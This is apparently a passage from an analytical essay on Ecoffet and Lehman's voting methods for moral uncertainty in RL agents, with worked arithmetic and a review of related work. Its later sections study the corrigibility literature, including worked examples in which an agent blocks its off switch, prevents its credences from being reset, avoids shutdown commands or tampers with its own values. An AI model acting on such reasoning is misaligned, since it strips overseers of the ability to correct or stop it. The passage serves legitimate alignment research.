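The trolley moves right across a small grid, one square per step, while the agent moves up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley goes down the side track.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, with utilitarianism and deontology as the theories. In every episode, the program drew X, the number of people on the main track, from the range 1 to 10. X did not have to be a whole number. They plotted the agent's choices every 500,000 steps.

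Most results come from the last plot. Where the plots kept changing, Ecoffet and Lehman used the one they judged to best represent the equilibrium. They published all 20 plots for each unstable experiment, so readers can check the choice. Nash voting was unstable more often than variance voting, and charging the square of each vote, which economists generally prefer, made Nash voting less stable.

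### Stakes and compromise

In the basic trolley problem, the agent should need less credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley as X, the number of people in the trolley's path, rises. With Nash voting, X made no difference. The theory with more credence always won, because there was only one decision and so neither theory had any reason to save its voting budget.

When each episode contained two trolley problems, the agent did not know in advance how many people would be on the track in the second, so a theory with little at stake in the first could benefit from saving its votes. The choice in the first problem then depended partly on X, though training was unstable.

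Variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single decision. Some simplified arithmetic, which does not come from the paper, shows by how much. Suppose the whole problem is one choice between two actions, with X equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 10. The σ for utilitarianism is then about 2.6 and the σ for deontology is 0.5. If C is the credence in utilitarianism, the agent diverts the trolley when

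C(X − 1)/2.6 > (1 − C)/0.5

It therefore needs a credence of about 0.84 to save two people, 0.57 to save five and 0.37 to save ten. These figures will not match the published plots exactly, because the real agent takes several steps and has four possible moves at each.

The test of compromise adds a third action and puts two people on the side track:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
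| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Utilitarianism favours pushing, and deontology favours doing nothing. Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but when X is large, diverting is nearly as good as pushing under utilitarianism and far better than pushing under deontology.

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose the compromise action. Suppose utilitarianism has 55% of the credence and spends its whole budget on pushing. Before weighting by credence, each unit that deontology spends can reduce pushing's lead over another action by only one unit. Deontology's 45% therefore cannot overcome that lead, and the theory with a bare majority of the credence gets its preferred action.

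Ecoffet and Lehman then made it harder for the voting networks to predict each other's votes. During training, they randomly assigned each network utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial theory that ranked diverting the trolley as worse than pushing. When they later paired utilitarianism with ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes chose the compromise, though training was again unstable. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

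Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. By the same simplified arithmetic, diverting wins with five people on the track when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 31% and 80%.

### The doomsday action

The last test adds to the basic trolley problem an action that harms many people. The action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is a bad choice under both. Yet with variance voting, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

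This happens because the new action stretches the two scales by different amounts. In the simplified version, the σ for utilitarianism rises from 2.6 to about 140, while the σ for deontology rises from 0.5 to about 4.5. The difference between one death and five then earns a much smaller utilitarian vote. The credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley changes as follows:

| People on the main track | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
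|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Nash voting gave the same results with and without the doomsday action.

A designer could delete any action that every theory ranks below some other action. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if a third theory with even a tiny credence favoured doomsday, the designer would have to restore that action, and it would distort the vote again. They suggest that the variance might be calculated using only the actions the agent takes, but leave this to future work.

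The fault also affects choices that don't involve catastrophic actions, because the variances depend on every situation in training. If X ranged from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, the credence needed to save five people in the simplified problem would rise from 0.57 to about 0.93, even though the agent would face the same choice. A designer using variance voting would therefore have to justify the mix of training situations as carefully as the credences.

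### Lotteries and the moral parliament

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules without chance, so it doesn't cover lotteries. The best-known lottery picks one theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence, and takes the action that theory prefers. It can never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. If one theory scores three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0, the middle action almost completely satisfies both, but the lottery will not select it.

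Other lotteries can choose compromises, but Ecoffet and Lehman object to all of them. Suppose the agent could shut down the internet forever. This would be terrible according to theories with 99.9% of the credence, but good according to an anti-technology theory with the other 0.1%. Any lottery that gives this theory influence in proportion to its credence leaves some chance that the agent will do it. If the chance is 0.1% at every step, the agent is more likely than not to have done it after about 700 steps, and almost certain to do it eventually. A designer could instead draw once from all possible policies before deployment, but many teams would be deploying agents and making their own draws, and each change of credences would seem to require a new draw.

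Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, offer a way to keep the benefits of a lottery without running one. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, a rule Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. Because the delegates believe even a small group might win, a majority has reason to offer it concessions. But the option with the most votes then wins, without a draw. The theory with 0.1% credence would have some bargaining power but almost no prospect of shutting down the internet.

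In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% credence in a rule against eating pork. The pie would please her most, so the view with the most credence recommends it. The other three views strongly oppose the pie, and one of them also strongly opposes the clams. No view strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on it, even though the views that strictly permit it have only 30% of her credence.

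This works only if the delegates never discover that there is no lottery. That is easy to stipulate in a thought experiment, but networks trained by trial and error would learn how the decisions were really made. A designer might train them with a real lottery and replace it with an ordinary vote afterwards. Ecoffet and Lehman's test with unknown opponents gives some reason to think such ignorance would encourage compromise, but neither paper tests this combination.

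The parliament's choices can also form a cycle, as Jason's three views do. If it handles each decision separately, it can produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Newberry and Ord note that putting all of a person's future decisions to one vote would solve this, but would be hopelessly complicated. The budget in Nash voting is a partial remedy, because a theory can concede one decision and save its votes for a later one that matters more by its standards.

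Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from bargaining theory. With two theories, the agent chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^C₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^C₂

where uᵢ is the option's score under theory i and dᵢ is the score if bargaining fails. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's result by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The formula also favours compromise. If three options score 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.7, and 0 and 1, with equal credences and both d values at 0, the middle option wins.

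However, the options in this framework include lotteries. When there are only two actions, the theories disagree about which is better, and failure to reach an agreement would give each theory its worst result, the agent would, under the formula, choose each action with a probability equal to its credence in the theories that favour it. In the basic trolley problem, the agent would therefore divert the trolley with a probability equal to its credence in utilitarianism, however many people were on the track. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their approach is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness.

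A divisible resource allows a simpler compromise. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses splitting charitable donations in proportion to credence in each moral theory. Trolley problems don't allow this, because the agent has to choose one option.

### Limits of the evidence and later tests

Each variant had only one training run, so the results cannot show how reliably either rule would work if the experiments were repeated. The main faults are still well supported because they follow from the rules themselves. Simple arithmetic shows that a majority always wins a single Nash vote between two theories and that a doomsday action distorts variance voting. There is much less evidence that neural networks can learn these rules reliably. When Ecoffet and Lehman combined the repeated decisions with the three-action problem, Nash voting was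 so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed.

The experiments also cannot show what would happen with three or more theories, which could form alliances, or in long episodes where the agent had to recognise harm for itself. Ecoffet and Lehman call for tests in more complex and realistic settings.

No later study seems to have run either rule in such a setting. The closest is *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 trolley-style scenarios, some with several trolleys and levers or a chance for the agent to sacrifice itself. It scores each agent from 0 to 1 on how well it follows a strictly ranked list of norms, and it has no credences or voting. Each norm far outweighs all the lower ones together. In an example with two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

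The most successful method subtracted a penalty for breaking the norms from the agent's ordinary reward. In one scenario, the agent could push one person, divert the trolley towards three or let it hit five, and the list of norms put avoiding direct personal harm first. This method scored 0.93, against 0.70 for one that set a limit on violations and 0.47 for acting at random. In two of the self-sacrifice scenarios, acting at random beat the method with the limit. These results are mildly encouraging for variance voting, which also trains an agent on one combined reward, but the experiments did not test how to set the weights when nobody knows which norm should come first.

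Kolker and colleagues do handle several theories at once, but replace credences with a ranking that allows ties. They test their planner on one case, in which a diabetic called Hal must decide whether to steal a neighbour's insulin. *MoralReason* (2025) uses language models instead of grids, and trains them by reinforcement learning with 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. The training is meant to make a model apply a specific framework, such as utilitarianism or deontology, consistently to new cases, so it does not test how a model should act when unsure which framework is right.

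## Judging the method as an approach to alignment

An agent could pass every trolley test and still resist shutdown, or pursue a mistaken goal very effectively. Ecoffet and Lehman don't claim to have ruled this out. Other researchers have also tried to make AI systems safer by leaving them unsure of their goals. In much of that work, the system can learn about those goals from what people do, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman's agent can't.

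### The difference from value learning

In value learning, an AI system infers a fact about people, namely what they want, from their behaviour, choices or feedback. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent has no such fact to infer, because its designer supplies both the moral theories and its credence in each.

Ecoffet and Lehman say that uncertainty about ethical theories is similar to uncertainty about a reward function, but that they focus on theories whose scores have no common scale. They suggest inferring a common scale from experts' answers to dilemmas, which would bring their method closer to work on reward uncertainty because it would use human choices as data. But the experts' answers would only determine how the theories' units compare, and the designer would still choose the theories and the credences.

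One difficulty with value learning is that a choice can fit several goals. Suppose a guest either wants tea or is equally happy with tea and coffee, and both possibilities start at 50%. If the guest takes tea, the probability that they wanted tea in particular rises only to two-thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational choice can leave this kind of doubt, when the same action is best for two possible goals.

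People may also want the wrong things. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that some people are sadists and that humanity's moral record gives little reason to assume its preferences are a safe target. A designer who starts from moral theories depends on having chosen good theories rather than on those preferences.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining many people's preferences only moves the designer's moral choices elsewhere. Someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which procedure should combine them.

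The example of a content-moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of a naked child in wartime, shows how much a procedure can matter. One point favours removing the picture, which is the protection of children. Two points favour keeping it, because it is in the public domain and historically important. A rule that requires two favourable points permits only keeping the picture. A rule that lets any unfavourable point veto an option permits neither, because each option has a point against it.

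This argument partly supports Ecoffet and Lehman, because their method makes the theories and credences explicit, so critics can challenge them. But it doesn't show that they chose the right theories or voting rules, and a designer who sets the credences by survey has to make the same choices about whom to ask and how. Baum and Slavkovik's formula for moral uncertainty doesn't help with the main technical problem either. It amounts to maximising expected choice-worthiness with uncertainty about the facts included, so it needs the common scale that Ecoffet and Lehman think may not exist.

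Baum and Slavkovik also think that individuals should make some decisions for themselves. Someone who believes that nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude pictures, whatever most people think. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent could allow for this by using different credences for each user.

### Whether the agent would let people switch it off

Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. An agent unsure of its moral views might seem likely to be corrigible, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed when this is true in *The Off-Switch Game*. Ecoffet and Lehman cite the work but never claim that their agents would accept correction.

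In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether an act would be good or bad for her. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her decision. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because she will allow the act if it would be good for her and stop it if it would be bad. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the act could be either.

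The result changes if the human makes mistakes. The following numbers do not come from either paper, and they assume that the agent's two theories share a scale. The agent has 60% credence in a theory that scores an act at +10 and 40% credence in a theory that scores it at −10. Doing nothing scores 0. Acting at once is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Now suppose the agent can wait for a person who identifies the correct theory with probability q, and who allows the act only if it is the first one. Waiting is worth

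0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4

This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. Waiting is worth 5 if the person is right nine times out of ten, and 1 if they are guessing. When the stakes are equal, waiting is better only if the person's chance of being right is higher than the agent's credence in its favoured theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

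Ecoffet and Lehman's agent lacks even this limited reason to wait. Waiting helps in the example because the person's decision is evidence about which theory is correct, but nothing that happens during an episode can change their agent's credences. It would value the act at 2 both before and after someone objected. If it expected people to stop it 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 1.2, so the off switch would only lower the value it expects.

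Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible rewards. Variance voting also reduces to a single reward once the variances settle. Moral uncertainty of this kind therefore affects which goal the agent pursues, but gives it no reason to let anyone interfere.

A designer could include a duty to accept shutdown in one of the theories, but the other theories could outvote that duty. With variance voting, this would be most likely when the decision mattered a lot under those other theories.

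The designer can also reset the credences without retraining the agent, but this correction comes from outside and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the experiments, the credences stayed the same throughout each episode, so the agent had no chance to learn to allow or prevent a reset. A more capable agent might see a reason to prevent one. If it had 80% credence in utilitarianism and expected the designer to cut this to 20%, it could predict that it would later let people die whom it would now save.

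### When the agent can learn

Letting the agent learn from people would restore its reason to defer, but perhaps only for a while. If the agent in the example became 95% confident in the first theory, waiting for a person would help only if that person was right more than 95% of the time.

The prospect of learning can also give the agent a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Suppose the agent could block the off switch, find out for certain which theory was correct without losing anything, and then act only if the first theory was correct. This plan is worth 6, because it has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and no chance of a loss. Waiting for the person is worth 10q − 4, which is less than 6 unless the person is infallible.

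This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar weakness. The human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

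The agent's refusal to defer might do no harm if it had discovered the truth. The greater danger is that it becomes confident but is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this can happen in a game where an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In one system out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system scores the −50 outcome as +54.

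The faulty system is still unsure what the human wants, but it expects the risky action to be worth at least 2 either way. No instruction, including one to shut down, can change its choice. The resulting disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases.

Carey finds that a hard-coded shutdown command solves the problem in the simplest version of the game. The human can order the safe action and then shutdown, which gains 1 if the system works and loses nothing if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Carey concludes that people need a shutdown mechanism that works even when the system's beliefs about their values are wrong, ideally one that depends only on a small, verified piece of code.

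### Agents that revise their own credences

Ecoffet and Lehman hope that reinforcement learning may one day produce "superhumanly ethical" agents from which people could learn, much as Go players have learned from Go programs. They connect this hope with agents that update their own credences, which are the hardest case for corrigibility. Such an agent would be most useful when it disagreed with people and was right, but people might be unable to tell whether it was right, because ethics has no test comparable to winning a game of Go.

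It is also unclear what should count as evidence for a moral theory. If human judgements count, the agent becomes a kind of value learner and the problem of fully updated deference returns. If the agent relies on its own reasoning, it may conclude that people should not oversee it. An agent that was good at moral philosophy would presumably have some doubt about whether serving human wishes is right. Training it to be certain might damage its reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts.

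The agent might also influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that hold and update a probability distribution over values, and so in effect select their future values. Suppose one moral theory is easy to satisfy and another is hard. An agent that judged the future by the theory it would hold at that time would have a reason to seek out arguments for the easy one. If it judged the future by its present credences, it would have a reason to avoid any argument that might change them. Dale and Saad warn of a similar problem they call value tampering, in which an AI system that responds to philosophical arguments might look for the ones that would change its values in the direction it prefers.

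Dale and Saad are most concerned about evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped people's values without tracking moral truth, so people have no justification for holding those values. They think it is safer for an AI system to respond too little to such arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe.

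Changes to the agent's concepts could be worse than changes to its credences. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure could lose the ability to represent ideas such as consent or harm, so corrections that involved those ideas would look like noise to it. The paper supports this with theory and illustrative experiments, but not with evidence from deployed systems.

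A more cautious design would use one system to study moral questions and another to act. The first would report its conclusions, and people would decide whether to change the second system's credences. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent would suit the second role. People might reject a correct conclusion, but a mistaken one would not change the agent's behaviour without their approval.

### Errors that all the theories share

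The claim that several theories restrain one another is plausible when they make different mistakes, as in the trolley experiments, but less so when they all share a mistake. In a real setting, utilitarian and deontological scores might both rely on the same program for detecting harm. If the program recorded a sedated patient as unharmed because the patient showed no distress, neither score would penalize the sedation. Carey's faulty system has this problem too, since every possibility it considers contains the same reversed sign.

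A strong optimiser makes shared errors worse, because it searches for the action with the highest score, and an action can score highly by being overrated. An example with illustrative numbers, which again comes from none of these papers, shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent chooses among equally good actions, and each theory's score for each action is wrong by a random, normally distributed amount. Half the variance of this error comes from a part shared by all the theories, and half from a part specific to each theory. The theories have equal credence, and the unit of measurement is the standard deviation of the shared part.

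| Theories | Actions searched | Average overrating of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Adding moral theories removes errors that differ between theories, but not errors that all of them share. An agent that weighs a hundred theories and searches a million actions goes further wrong than one that follows a single theory and searches a thousand actions.

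The best reply is that no one expects moral uncertainty to remove every error. An agent with a single theory has the shared errors as well as the errors specific to its own theory, so adding other theories should usually help. I think this is a good reason to prefer several theories to one, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent is safe. That depends a lot on whether the theories get their information from independent sources. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments couldn't test this, because the simulation reported every harm correctly.

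Dale and Saad suggest a stricter safeguard: giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. People could update the members and could also have a veto. Dale and Saad cite Newberry and Ord's parliament but not Ecoffet and Lehman. As a test, they propose giving three versions of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad is merely a product of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If consensus were required, a single vote against would prevent the killing.

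Three versions of one model would probably share many errors, even if they were assigned very different outlooks. Dale and Saad mention varying the members' architecture and training data, which would address this better than giving each a different moral theory.

Requiring agreement also conflicts with proportional say. In the basic trolley problem, deontology could veto diverting the trolley even with 1% credence, so the agent would do nothing however many people were on the track. Forbidding only irreversible actions would rule out shutting down the internet forever, but it wouldn't settle the trolley problem, where someone may die whatever the agent does. Dale and Saad accept that their approach loses much of its appeal where delay is dangerous, and give highway driving as an example. Self-driving cars are also the first example Ecoffet and Lehman give of machines that will have to make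 moral decisions.
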